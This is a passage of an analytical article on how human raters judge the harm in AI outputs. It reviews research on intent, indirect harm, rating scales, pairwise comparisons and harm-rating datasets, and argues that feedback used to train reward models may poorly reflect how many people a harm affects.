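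Perceived intent can also change how people see the victim. In an experiment described in Scientific American, people read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who thought the nurse did it deliberately credited the patient with more mental capacity than those who thought it was an accident. Similarly, a rater who reads a hateful reply might imagine a particularly hurt recipient, even though the conversation contains no information about the recipient.

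Good intentions may make harm look smaller. In an experiment in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm in a case of cultural appropriation. The ratings averaged 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when the description left their intentions open, and 2.32 when their intentions were good. White participants saw less harm overall than Black participants, and the effect of intent also differed between the groups. Judgments of the same offensive AI output could therefore depend a good deal on who the raters are.

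These findings suggest that raters would judge the salary advice less harshly than the slur. People rarely use slurs by accident, so a slur looks deliberate, while a low salary figure in a friendly reply looks like an honest attempt to help. This assumes that raters attribute something like intentions to a chatbot, which experiments about people can't establish. Joshua Knobe found that people judge harmful side effects on the environment to be intentional, but not helpful ones, so raters might judge the advice much more harshly if they learned that the developer knew about the salary problem and ignored it.

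Ratings also depend heavily on what the developer asks. In a review of this research, *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that judgments of how *wrong* an act is depend mostly on intentions, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend heavily on outcomes. People who are distracted or short of time tend to give less weight to intentions and more to visible outcomes. Hurried raters might therefore be less influenced by apparent malice, but they would hardly be more likely to notice the salary problem because, as Kupfer and colleagues point out, working out a harm that arises through a complicated chain of events also takes mental effort.

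Users expect a chatbot to make small mistakes but not to insult them, so a slur is also surprising, which could add to its effect. In four studies reported in *Expectations bias judgments of harm against others*, Powell and Horne found that people judged similar harms to be worse when the victim had been less likely to suffer them.

### Harm at one remove

The salary advice causes harm indirectly, when a woman follows it and an employer then pays her less. In 2002, Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found that people consider harm less wrong when it is a by-product of an action than when the action causes it directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the study with two of its eight scenarios. In one, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, and can do so directly, by lowering his priority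 score by 20 points, or indirectly, by raising everyone else's by 20. The man loses his place either way. In the other, a zookeeper fights a parasite either by poisoning five species that carry it or by poisoning the parasite itself, which also wipes out five species.

The original effect averaged 0.70 standard deviations across all eight scenarios in a sample of 54 people. Ziano and colleagues found effects of 0.55 and 0.41 among 46 students in Hong Kong, and 0.24 and 0.36 among 314 Americans. So the effect is probably real, but weaker than the original study suggested.

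The effect of directness also seems to come from a minority of people. The published averages and standard deviations imply that just over half of the Americans judged the two options in the liver scenario equally wrong. About 30% thought the direct option was worse, and about 15% thought the indirect one was. If raters are similar to these participants, directness would strongly influence some of them but have no effect on many others, and a majority vote could hide its influence.

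Participants saw both options together, so a side-by-side comparison doesn't reliably remove the preference. Comparison may matter more when someone causes harm through another person. Ziano and colleagues note that in the experiments in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009), people's leniency toward indirect harm depended on whether they judged the cases separately or together.

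Legal judgments show a similar pattern. *Vicarious Windfalls* reports three experiments about a toxic exposure lawsuit, in which people awarded lower punitive damages against an indirectly responsible company than against the agent who directly harmed the plaintiff. A rater might likewise assign much of the blame for a low salary to the employer, whereas a slur reaches the reader directly from the chatbot.

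### How much of this is bias?

Several of these tendencies have a reasonable defense. The rater can see the slur, so it certainly exists, while the salary advice harms a woman only if she follows it and her employer would have paid more. Under the expected-harm benchmark, a less likely harm should count for less.

But the discount has to match the odds. Over 100,000 women, uncertainty about which ones will lose money mostly averages out. A rater has a much better reason to hesitate when they don't know whether the true rate is one in 100 or one in a million, because that uncertainty doesn't average out.

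Another defense of harsh judgment concerns responsibility. Deliberate wrongdoers may do it again, and punishing them may deter others, so it makes sense to blame them more. But this doesn't justify adding up a town's losses incorrectly. When a developer asks how much harm an output does, the estimate should rise for apparent malice only if the malice itself causes additional hurt. Malice often does so in the case of a slur, because part of the injury comes from the contempt the word expresses.

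The most serious objection to the word "bias" is that consequences may not be all that matters. *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) describes the common view that ethics constrains people much as the law does, so that an act can be forbidden even when it is the best thing to do. Someone who holds this view could judge a slur to be worse than a larger, diffuse harm without misjudging the size of either.

One reply is that such a view supports a fixed penalty for the act, not indifference to scale. A rater could score outputs like this:

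judged badness = fixed penalty for the kind of act + expected harm

In the example that introduced the benchmark, the slur did 1 unit of expected harm and the wrong medical advice did 300. If we add a fixed penalty of 50 units for slurs, the slur scores 51 and the advice is still worse. With a penalty of 500, the slur scores 501 and becomes the worse output. But if the advice reaches a million users instead of 100,000, its expected harm rises to 3,000 units and it is worse again. A fixed penalty alone therefore can't justify rating the slur as worse no matter how many users the advice reaches.

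An absolute prohibition on slurs would make the penalty for saying one infinite. It would forbid saying a slur even to stop a bomb, a dilemma that people have put to ChatGPT. Even then, the prohibition would not justify treating bad advice to 1,000 people as equal to bad advice to a million. The number of slurs would also still matter, because a chatbot that insults 1,000 users with slurs has broken the rule 1,000 times.

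People's choices seem to include something like a fixed penalty for causing any harm. *Moral Choice When Harming Is Unavoidable* reports six studies with 2,152 people, who strongly preferred to avoid a harmful act altogether when they could. When every option involved some harm, they were much less reluctant to cause more harm for a greater benefit. The step from no harm to some harm apparently matters more to people than further increases in harm. A moral rule against harming can explain the large first step, but it doesn't explain why further increases count for so little.

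The moral defense also does not cleanly separate the slur from the salary advice. Giving women worse advice because they are women is discrimination, which many people consider wrong in itself, however small the loss. A rater who penalizes the slur because it treats someone as inferior has much the same reason to penalize the advice.

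## What rating scales and pairwise comparisons record

A rater who correctly sees that one harm is far larger than another can still record only what the rating form allows. Suppose a rater scoring harm from 0 to 4 gives a slur a 4, then comes to the wrong medical advice, which the rater knows will reach 100,000 users and considers 300 times as bad. The highest score available is still 4. Lowering the slur's score wouldn't help much, because it would have to be about 0.013 to reflect that ratio. On a form with only "safe" and "unsafe", the rater would mark both replies "unsafe".

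Much of the evidence on what information rating scales fail to record comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI. Two recent analyses are more direct because they used harm ratings of AI prompts and images, but neither tested whether scores rise with the number of people harmed.

### Scores given in isolation

In separate evaluation, a person judges one item alone, while in joint evaluation, the person judges it beside others. Christopher Hsee proposed that the difference matters most for features that are hard to evaluate alone. In one of his experiments, people who saw only an intact used music dictionary with 10,000 entries offered more than people who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary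 to compare it with.

Offensiveness is easy to judge in a single reply, but scope is hard to judge without a comparison. A rater who scores one reply at a time may therefore rely on how offensive it is, even if the form states how many users will see it.

A further problem is that the meaning of the words on a rating scale depends on what the rater has in mind. In nine experiments reported in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), Chituc, Crockett and Scholl showed that people's ratings could make a humiliating prank look as immoral as an internationally recognized war crime involving murder, or worse. In posts about the paper, Chituc (2025) explains that people rated the war crime as clearly worse only when they judged the two together. Presumably none of the participants thought the prank was worse. They were using the scale the way people use everyday adjectives.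 As Chituc points out, someone who says they own a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger.

An older and more famous demonstration is weaker than it looked. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum reported that people rated the number 9 as larger than 221 when each person saw only one of them. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with 444 people. On Birnbaum's scale from 1 to 10, 9 again got the higher average rating, 6.10 against 4.51. But more than half of the people who judged 9 gave it a 9, apparently confusing the rating scale with the number they were judging. On a slider without numbers, 221 got the higher rating, 3.79 against 2.61.

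The same researchers still found shifting standards where that confusion was impossible. On the slider, people rated −2 as larger than 2, probably because the minus sign made them think of negative numbers. Shifting standards don't usually reverse a very large difference. More often, they may shrink it. For example, 221 is about 25 times as large as 9, but its rating was only 1.2 points higher.

If one rater spends the day on hate speech and another on health advice, each could easily save the top score of 4 for the worst reply in their own batch. The dataset would then contain the same 4 for a slur and for advice to take a dangerous dose, without showing that the two raters meant different things by it.

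### What a benchmark repairs

Magnitude estimation deals with shifting standards by giving everyone the same reference case. A researcher might set a petty theft at 10 and ask people to score other acts in proportion, so that an act five times as bad gets 50. The scale has no upper limit. Chituc and colleagues report that the absurd result disappeared when they used this method, and that people rated the war crime as clearly worse whether they judged the two acts together or separately.

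Magnitude estimation also reversed the interpretation of a recent study of moral luck, the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when chance makes its outcome worse. It supported essentially the opposite conclusion to what the original ratings had suggested. A poor scale can therefore lead researchers to misinterpret a result that looks clear, which is worse than adding noise.

Giving raters benchmarks doesn't ensure that their ratings reflect the number of victims. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* describes a study in which 151 undergraduates rated wrongness from 0 to 100, using benchmarks from a national survey of crime severity. The benchmarks put a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bombing that killed 20 people at 70, which is twice the score for 20 times as many deaths. A participant who followed them would reproduce this very weak response to scope, so a developer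 who wrote benchmarks for AI raters would have to decide how much the score should rise with the number of victims.

A shared benchmark also doesn't show whether one person feels more strongly than another. Chituc gives the example of supertasters, who taste everything more intensely than other people. They can give a taste the same "very strong" score as everyone else while experiencing a much stronger sensation. Similarly, if one rater found every harm, including the reference case, twice as upsetting as another rater did, the two raters' scores relative to that case would be identical.

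Ordinary scales can also create apparent differences between groups. Chituc and coauthors twice replicated a reported sex difference in anger on a 10-point scale, but it disappeared on a scale designed to allow for differences in what people mean by "very strong". When one group of raters gives higher harm scores than another, developers should likewise consider that the groups may be using the scale differently.

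### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports how people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed when they used scales with an upper limit to rate how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be. Their answers were much more erratic when they named punitive damages in dollars, with no upper limit. The dollar awards remained erratic when individual answers were combined into simulated juries.

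Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* that the agreement was strong on a scale from 0 to 6 and extended across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Exxon, which had an interest in evidence that juries are unpredictable, helped pay for the research.

These results might seem to favor the bounded scale, since developers like raters to agree. But people can agree because the scale leaves out the thing they would disagree about. Consider two hypothetical jurors who judge the same two cases:

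| | Milder case | Worse case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A, dollars | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |
| Juror B, dollars | $1 million | $10 million | 10 |
| Both jurors, 0–6 scale | 4 | 5 | hidden |

The two jurors agree perfectly on the bounded scale but disagree tenfold in dollars about each case. Both still think the worse case deserves ten times as much as the other. The dollar amounts reflect both that shared ratio and each juror's own idea of a large sum. Dividing each juror's awards by the same juror's award in a reference case would remove the effect of these individual ideas. Magnitude estimation does roughly this by fixing the benchmark in advance.

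Kahneman and colleagues found that dollar awards depended strongly on how badly the plaintiff had been hurt. They also depended strongly on the size of the company, which may be relevant to deterrence but isn't part of the harm. The effect of one plaintiff's injury shows sensitivity to severity rather than scope. In a 1999 paper that treats dollar answers as expressions of attitude, Kahneman and colleagues list insensitivity to scope and high variability among the typical features of such answers. Removing the upper limit of a scale allows people to express scope, but many still don't.

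A later book reported about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. Feigenson notes in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* that deliberation made awards larger and more variable.

### Comparisons within a single prompt

Pairwise comparison avoids many of these difficulties. The rater sees both replies and only has to say which is worse, so it doesn't matter what a score of 4 means. But in the usual setup, both replies answer the same message. A rater may compare a reply containing a slur with a polite reply, and later compare correct medical advice with wrong advice, but nobody asks the rater whether the slur is worse than the wrong advice.

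No amount of this data would settle whether the slur or the wrong advice is worse. A reward model learns from the difference between its scores for two replies to the same message. Suppose it gives the polite reply 2 and the slur −3, a difference of 5, and gives the correct advice 2 and the wrong advice 1, a difference of 1. Adding 10 to both scores in the slur conversation makes them 12 and 7. The difference is still 5, so the new scores fit the raters' choices equally well, but the slur now scores higher than the wrong advice instead of lower. A trained reward model will put the two in some order, but that order comes from how the model generalizes, because no rater compared them.

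A developer has to weigh harms in different conversations against each other, even though a chatbot chooses only among possible replies to the message in front of it. Training adjusts one model for all its conversations, and a change that makes slurs rarer might make medical answers slightly worse. To decide whether to accept that change, the developer needs some idea of how the two harms compare.

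Agreement among raters is a poor measure of how much harm a response would do. Suppose 95 out of 100 raters reject a response containing a slur, while only 60 out of 100 reject one containing wrong advice, because the error is hard to spot. The slur would look like the more serious problem, but the figures would be the same whether the wrong advice harmed ten people or ten million.

A rater may occasionally have to weigh one kind of harm against another, for example when one reply is insulting but accurate and the other is polite but wrong. That comparison is more informative, although the rater still sees only one conversation. Ranking several replies instead of two, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, gives more comparisons, but they are all between replies to the same prompt.

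Some interfaces also ask *how much* worse one reply is, and the answer may depend on which reply the rater reads first. Geiser and colleagues found that people distinguish less between two wrongs when they start with the worse one. A rater who reads the more harmful reply first might therefore report a smaller gap.

### Whether a higher score means a worse harm

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two metrics that developers could use to check whether their raters' scores convey degrees of harm. They tried the metrics on a dataset of AI-generated images. Crowd raters from different demographic groups scored each image and its prompt from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), while expert raters followed written guidelines and marked each pair safe or unsafe.

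Weighted recall area, or WRA, measures how well a rater separates unsafe images from safe ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures:

WRA = sum over each score *s* of P(score below *s*, if safe) × P(score exactly *s*, if unsafe)

Monotonic precision area, or MPA, measures whether each step up the scale corresponds to a more severe harm. Its starting point is the precision of each score, meaning the share of images with exactly that score that the experts marked unsafe:

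MPA = (1/*N*) × sum over each score *s*, and each lower score *i*, of [precision of *s* − highest precision among scores 0 to *i*]

*N* is the largest total that the scale allows, so that the result cannot exceed 1. If the total is negative, MPA is 0.

Suppose two raters score the same 40 images on a scale from 0 to 3, so *N* is 4. The experts marked 20 of the images safe and 20 unsafe.

| Score | Rater A: safe / unsafe | Precision | Rater B: safe / unsafe | Precision |
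|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 / 1 | 0.10 | 17 / 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 7 / 3 | 0.30 | 0 / 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 / 7 | 0.70 | 1 / 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 / 9 | 0.90 | 2 / 8 | 0.80 |

Both raters separate safe from unsafe images fairly well. Rater B's WRA is (17/20 × 5/20) + (17/20 × 4/20) + (18/20 × 8/20), or 0.74, and the same calculation gives 0.78 for Rater A.

Their MPAs are much further apart. For Rater B, a score of 1 contributes 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85. A score of 2 contributes (0.80 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 1.00) = 0.45, and a score of 3 contributes (0.80 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 1.00) + (0.80 − 1.00) = 0.25. The total is 1.55, which gives an MPA of 0.39. Rater A's three contributions are 0.20, 1.00 and 1.60, for an MPA of 0.70. An image that Rater B scores above 0 is probably unsafe, but a 3 is no stronger evidence of that than a 1.

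Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real raters. For sexual content, Latinx and White raters had similar WRAs (0.62 and 0.64), but Latinx raters had a lower MPA (0.34, compared with 0.45). Across the whole dataset, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest MPAs but separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. More familiar statistics, such as the rank correlation Kendall's τ, mostly followed WRA, so a developer who relied on them could miss the difference in MPA.

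Raters in general responded less to the severity of bias than to the severity of sexual or violent content. The researchers attribute this to bias being harder to judge objectively. If this carries over to text, raters would have particular trouble judging the severity of harms like the unequal salary advice, even when they recognize that something is wrong.

A group's MPA depends on the reference its ratings are compared with, so a low value doesn't prove that the group is careless. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other crowd raters instead of the experts, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both metrics, which had not been true against the expert guidelines. The researchers suspect that the crowd's judgment misses distinctions that matter to historically marginalized groups. They warn against using the metrics to exclude anyone, but propose selecting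 the most responsive raters from every group.

Neither reference measures actual harm. Five experts voted each image either "safe" or "unsafe", so greater severity in effect means that more experts objected. An image that five experts find slightly unsafe counts as worse than one that three find appalling and two consider safe. If all the experts overlook a subtle harm, a crowd rater who notices it will look less responsive. Both metrics concern only severity, so a rater could get excellent results on both while ignoring how many people an image might harm.

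### Scores that change with the wording

A person using a good scale should at least give similar scores to requests that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, which gave 281 comparisons between two scores from the same person. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons, but differed by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

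In four other pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. Raters reversed this order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. One of these pairs resembles a test of scope, because the worse prompt described more of the same harm. It asked for a story about children systematically abusing a cat over several days, while the other asked for a description of children tormenting one. One rater gave the first prompt 6 and the second 100.

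These swings are large compared with the effect of quantity in some experiments. In Rottman and Young's first study, larger quantities raised the wrongness ratings of harmful acts by less than 15 points out of 100 on average. For some raters, a change of wording shifted scores by more than twice as much. Averaging many people's scores would remove most of this noise if it were random.

However, the inconsistency was apparently not random. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so including them made prompts look less harmful. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, and it means a developer's rule about which raters to keep could decide those labels.

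The labels left after filtering are not clearly better. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, so part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could come from the scale's limits. Ghafouri and colleagues don't test the filtered labels against measured harm, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

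The wording results also come from only seven pairs of prompts, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent. In one pair, about reverse-engineering an app, the first prompt asked how a security researcher would do it without exploiting anything, and the second came from someone studying penetration testing. One participant scored the two prompts 81 points apart. A careful rater might see a real difference between them, though perhaps not one that large. In a small follow-up survey with minor changes in wording, about 13% of participants still gave inconsistent scores.

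In another dataset, PRISM, some people scored exactly the same exchange more than once, so the question of equivalence doesn't arise. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that scores can differ widely without any change in wording, but not how often this happens.

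## How raters weigh different harms in AI requests and outputs

Individual harm scores are noisy, but averages over many people may still show which kinds of harm raters treat as worse. The studies in this section measured people's judgments of AI requests, AI outputs or other online content, so they are more relevant here than the experiments about birds and fraud. Most provide direct evidence of how raters compare different kinds of harm. The studies provide much less evidence about scope, because none varied only the number of people harmed.

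### One hundred people, 150 requests

The most detailed evidence comes from PluriHarms, the dataset in which some people gave very different scores to nearly identical prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built it from 5,692 requests in an existing safety benchmark. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. One series runs from a question about the legal steps for buying a firearm to a request for a guide to smuggling and selling guns on the black market. They then used an algorithm to pick 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

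One hundred people in the United States then rated the harmfulness of every prompt from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had answered it helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. People used their own values to rate prompts between those points.

To find out what drove the scores, the researchers needed to describe each prompt in numbers, and they used two more AI models to do it. SafetyAnalyst listed the harmful actions that an answer might involve, in 16 categories such as criminal activities, and the harmful effects that might follow, in 7 categories such as physical harm. Kaleido identified the values, rights and duties at stake, which the researchers grouped into 39 themes such as privacy. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

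rating = the rater's general harshness + *b*₁ × feature 1 + *b*₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each coefficient *b* estimates how much the rating changes when one feature is stronger and all the others stay the same. The method drops features that add little to the prediction. It kept 42, and 36 of those had statistically significant coefficients.

Child harm, self-harm, criminal activities and several features concerning basic rights and fairness were associated with higher ratings, while psychological harm, social harm, and cultural diversity and inclusion were associated with lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that people tend to give immediate, tangible risks more weight than abstract, institutional or psychological concerns.

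The findings partly support critics' fears about human feedback. Raters did seem to give less weight to harms that are hard to picture, but the features that raised their ratings were mostly serious dangers rather than rude words.

### Reading the coefficients

Psychological harm can have a negative coefficient even if it concerns raters. Suppose a typical request scores 40, a strong self-harm feature adds 30 points, and a strong psychological-harm feature subtracts 5. A request with both features would score 65, well above the typical request. Requests about self-harm usually involve psychological harm too, so the regression may attribute raters' concern about both to the self-harm feature. Li and colleagues limited this overlap, but their limit still allowed the other features to predict up to 80% of the variation in any one feature.

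The AI-generated labels could also produce a misleading coefficient. If SafetyAnalyst listed psychological harm for many mild requests, such as a question about how to end a relationship, the feature could be associated with low ratings because those requests were mild, even if raters took severe psychological harm very seriously.

The results are probably less certain than the number of significant features suggests. The 15,000 ratings covered only 150 prompts, and a hundred ratings of one self-harm prompt reveal little about self-harm prompts in general. The regression accounted for some raters being harsher than others but, as Li and colleagues describe it, not for people disliking some prompts for reasons outside the listed features.

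The features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Individual scores are hard to predict from the text alone, and even a much richer numerical description of each prompt, taken from inside another language model, explained only 39%. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between people. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's scores were off by about 20 points on average when it was given 100 of that person's other ratings, and by about 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning whether a person scores high or low. Still, a single list of coefficients describes an average rater, and few real raters closely resemble that average.

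The scale may also have influenced the results. Its worst example was a crime against children, which raters had just learned to score as 100, so any request involving children or crime resembled that example.

Even if every coefficient were right, the study would provide almost no evidence about the slur and the wrong medical advice. People rated requests, so they never saw an offensive reply. They also assumed that the AI's answer was accurate, which rules out harm from a subtle error. Some requests could obviously affect more people than others, but no feature recorded how many. Child trafficking is both vivid and extremely severe, and because the regression didn't measure these qualities separately, it can't show which of them raised the score.

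### What raters notice in a picture

People's explanations of their ratings also help show what catches their attention. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 637 people who rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. The 1,000 images came from a collection of prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures. Each person saw about 50 images with their prompts and could add comments. The researchers analyzed 5,372 comments.

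From these comments, Wang and colleagues concluded that some harms draw raters' attention away from others. Nudity in particular seemed to outweigh stereotypes and violence. They suggest that this is because nudity is easy to recognize, whereas judging a stereotype is a matter of degree. This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing salience bias in ratings of AI outputs. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that raters responded less to the severity of bias than to the severity of sexual or violent content. However, the two papers share authors and concern similar images, so they may not be independent evidence.

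The observation comes from reading comments, and the researchers did not test it by adding nudity to an image and checking whether people overlooked its other problems. One of their own examples doesn't fit it very well, since 19 people marked a picture of a secretary sitting on a table as sexual and 18 marked it as a stereotype. Comments are also an uneven sample, because a third of the raters left none and 14% left more than 20 each.

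People's reactions to visual faults were clearer signs of misplaced attention. The instructions didn't mention image quality, but people described badly drawn faces and misplaced body parts as disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Another image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Most people who explained why it was harmful called it violent, apparently because the paint looked like blood. The ratings aren't simply wrong, since such a picture could upset a viewer, but a developer would be mistaken to read them as reports of violent content.

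People also rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves. Men's ratings averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The gap appeared in all five ethnic groups, though it was much smaller among Black raters. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that raters think about collective vulnerability. That would be encouraging, because it would mean raters look beyond their own reactions.

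The wording of the question makes that reading doubtful. It asked how harmful others *would find* the image, so respondents were predicting other people's opinions. A respondent could expect others to be more easily offended without considering how many people the image might harm.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to label the moral concerns in each comment. Harm ratings tended to be higher when comments mentioned purity (a concern linked to disgust), care or equality. Purity had the largest coefficient (0.85, compared with 0.79 and 0.76), but this result deserves little weight. When Wang and colleagues tested the labeling method on Reddit posts that people had already labeled, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and it was right about only 31% of the posts it labeled as purity.

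### When the raters are psychiatrists

Experts might be better at judging subtle harms. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* describes a test in which three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They used a detailed scoring guide and spent 90 minutes practicing with it together. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of any potential harm.

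The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. Across all the scores, only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. For severity and likelihood of harm, the figures were only 19% and 16%. This may be partly because the replies didn't differ much. One psychiatrist's scores for both kinds of harm averaged above 4.7 out of 5, and when scores bunch at one end of a scale, even small disagreements make reliability look poor.

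Psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers stress that experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest. But on a five-point scale, the average deviation between psychiatrists was only 0.14 points larger for suicide than for ADHD, and they disagreed slightly more about low-severity cases than about moderate ones.

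The scores for severity and likelihood were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and recorded it twice. This matters because the expected-harm benchmark multiplies severity by probability. If a rater feels that one reply is twice as risky as another, and scores the first 4 on both scales and the second 2 on both, the products are 16 and 4. A twofold difference in perceived risk becomes a fourfold difference in estimated harm. Asking raters to score severity and likelihood can produce a sound estimate only if they can judge the two separately.

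In interviews, the psychiatrists described three different ideas of what makes a reply harmful. The first looked for replies that could directly hurt someone and mostly didn't penalize missed opportunities to help. The second worried that a safe but cold reply might make a person close the chat and never seek help again. The third emphasized culture and wanted the AI to state plainly that it was not a professional. The harm that worried the second psychiatrist is subtle because nothing in the reply looks dangerous. Whether a rater counts it depends on what the rater already believes about how people come to harm.

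The interviews also support the idea that raters judge a reply by picturing one recipient. The second psychiatrist explained the difference in the psychiatrists' scores by saying, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The first pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. Both had the expertise they needed, but the text didn't include who would read the reply or what would happen next. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, but any expert who reads a single reply would lack the same information.

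### Where slurs rank

Surveys of online content let people compare a wider range of harms, including slurs, physical danger and harm to society. They are indirect evidence about AI feedback because they mostly cover posts by people, and readers may blame a person for a post more readily than they blame a chatbot for a reply.

In *Online Harms in Singapore*, Chew, Soon and Kaur (2025) surveyed 600 residents about 16 online harms. Respondents repeatedly picked the most and least severe harms from a short list, so they had to weigh different harms against each other. The researchers used these choices to calculate each harm's share of perceived severity, with the shares adding up to 100%. For any two harms, dividing the first harm's share by the sum of both shares estimates how often people would judge the first to be worse.

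| Online harm | Share of perceived severity | Estimated chance of being judged worse than slurs against groups in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images recorded without consent | 10.8% | 67% |
| Promotion of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders | 8.9% | 62% |
| Targeted harassment | 8.0% | 60% |
| Content endangering public health during a crisis | 6.6% | 55% |
| Slurs against groups in Singapore | 5.4% | – |
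| Health misinformation, such as unproven treatments | 4.6% | 46% |
| Slurs against groups elsewhere | 3.7% | 41% |
| Campaigns to "cancel" someone | 3.1% | 36% |

These results are evidence against the claim that people consider offensive words worse than every other harm. Slurs against local groups ranked tenth of 16 harms, well below the promotion of self-harm. The researchers had also left out child sexual exploitation and terrorism-related content because people in earlier discussion groups consistently ranked them near the top. Of the 79 people in those groups, 67 put child exploitation among the three worst harms.

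The comparison between slurs and health misinformation is the closest these surveys come to the choice between the slur and the wrong medical advice. People judged slurs slightly worse, by an estimated 54 to 46. During a health crisis, when the danger is more obvious, they judged health misinformation worse. This reversal could be a sensible response to higher stakes or a result of salience bias, since a crisis makes a threat both larger and more vivid.

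Discussion-group members said they ranked false information low because, as one put it, it "has become so normalised, it has lost some of its impact". Under the expected-harm benchmark, a harm does more total damage as it becomes more common, but people may get used to it and feel less alarmed. The same could happen to raters who read slightly wrong answers every day.

Chew and colleagues also asked what had influenced people's judgments. About 71% said the number of people likely to be affected was very or extremely important, and 74% said the same about the severity of harm to individuals. So most people agree in principle that scope matters. But it is much harder to adjust a judgment in proportion to the number of people affected, and the survey didn't vary that number to test whether people do.

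A larger international survey found a similar order. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, with each person judging half of them. For each item, people set a fine for whoever had posted it, said how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

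The researchers grouped the items and ranked them from 1 (most severe) to 66. The median rank was 10 for content involving vulnerable groups such as children, 15.5 for financial harm, 23 for mass-scale harm such as terrorism, 36 for sexual content, and 60.5 for platform abuse and spam. But mass-scale harms made up most of the top six items in every country. People evidently don't ignore large harms that are as easy to picture as a terrorist attack.

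Clickbait came last in six of the countries and second to last in the other two. It is a good example of a diffuse harm because each post wastes a little of many people's time. But respondents judged a single post without being told the size of its audience, so a low ranking could be reasonable. Someone who would impose a tiny fine for one clickbait post might still think a billion of them do serious damage.

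Jiang and colleagues also found that the apparent gaps between harms depended heavily on the answer format. On the five-point scale, Americans' average score for child exploitation imagery was 1.88 times their score for clickbait. When they could name any amount of money, the ratio was almost 15. The direction of this result is believable, since it fits other evidence that bounded scales compress differences, but the figure of 15 is unreliable because it depends on how the researchers rescaled the answers. To compare people who thought in different currencies and amounts, they set each person's lowest answer to 0 and highest to 550,000. If someone's lowest fine was $10 for clickbait and they fined child exploitation $1,000, they expressed a hundredfold difference, but the rescaling turns the $10 into 0 and destroys that ratio.

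The researchers warn platforms not to treat the lowest-ranked items as unimportant, because ordinary users may not know what damage those items do. For example, Americans ranked depictions of eating disorders low. Someone who knows little about anorexia might see only a thin person in the picture. This is a different problem from caring too little about a known harm, and better instructions about scope wouldn't solve it.

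### What the instructions leave out

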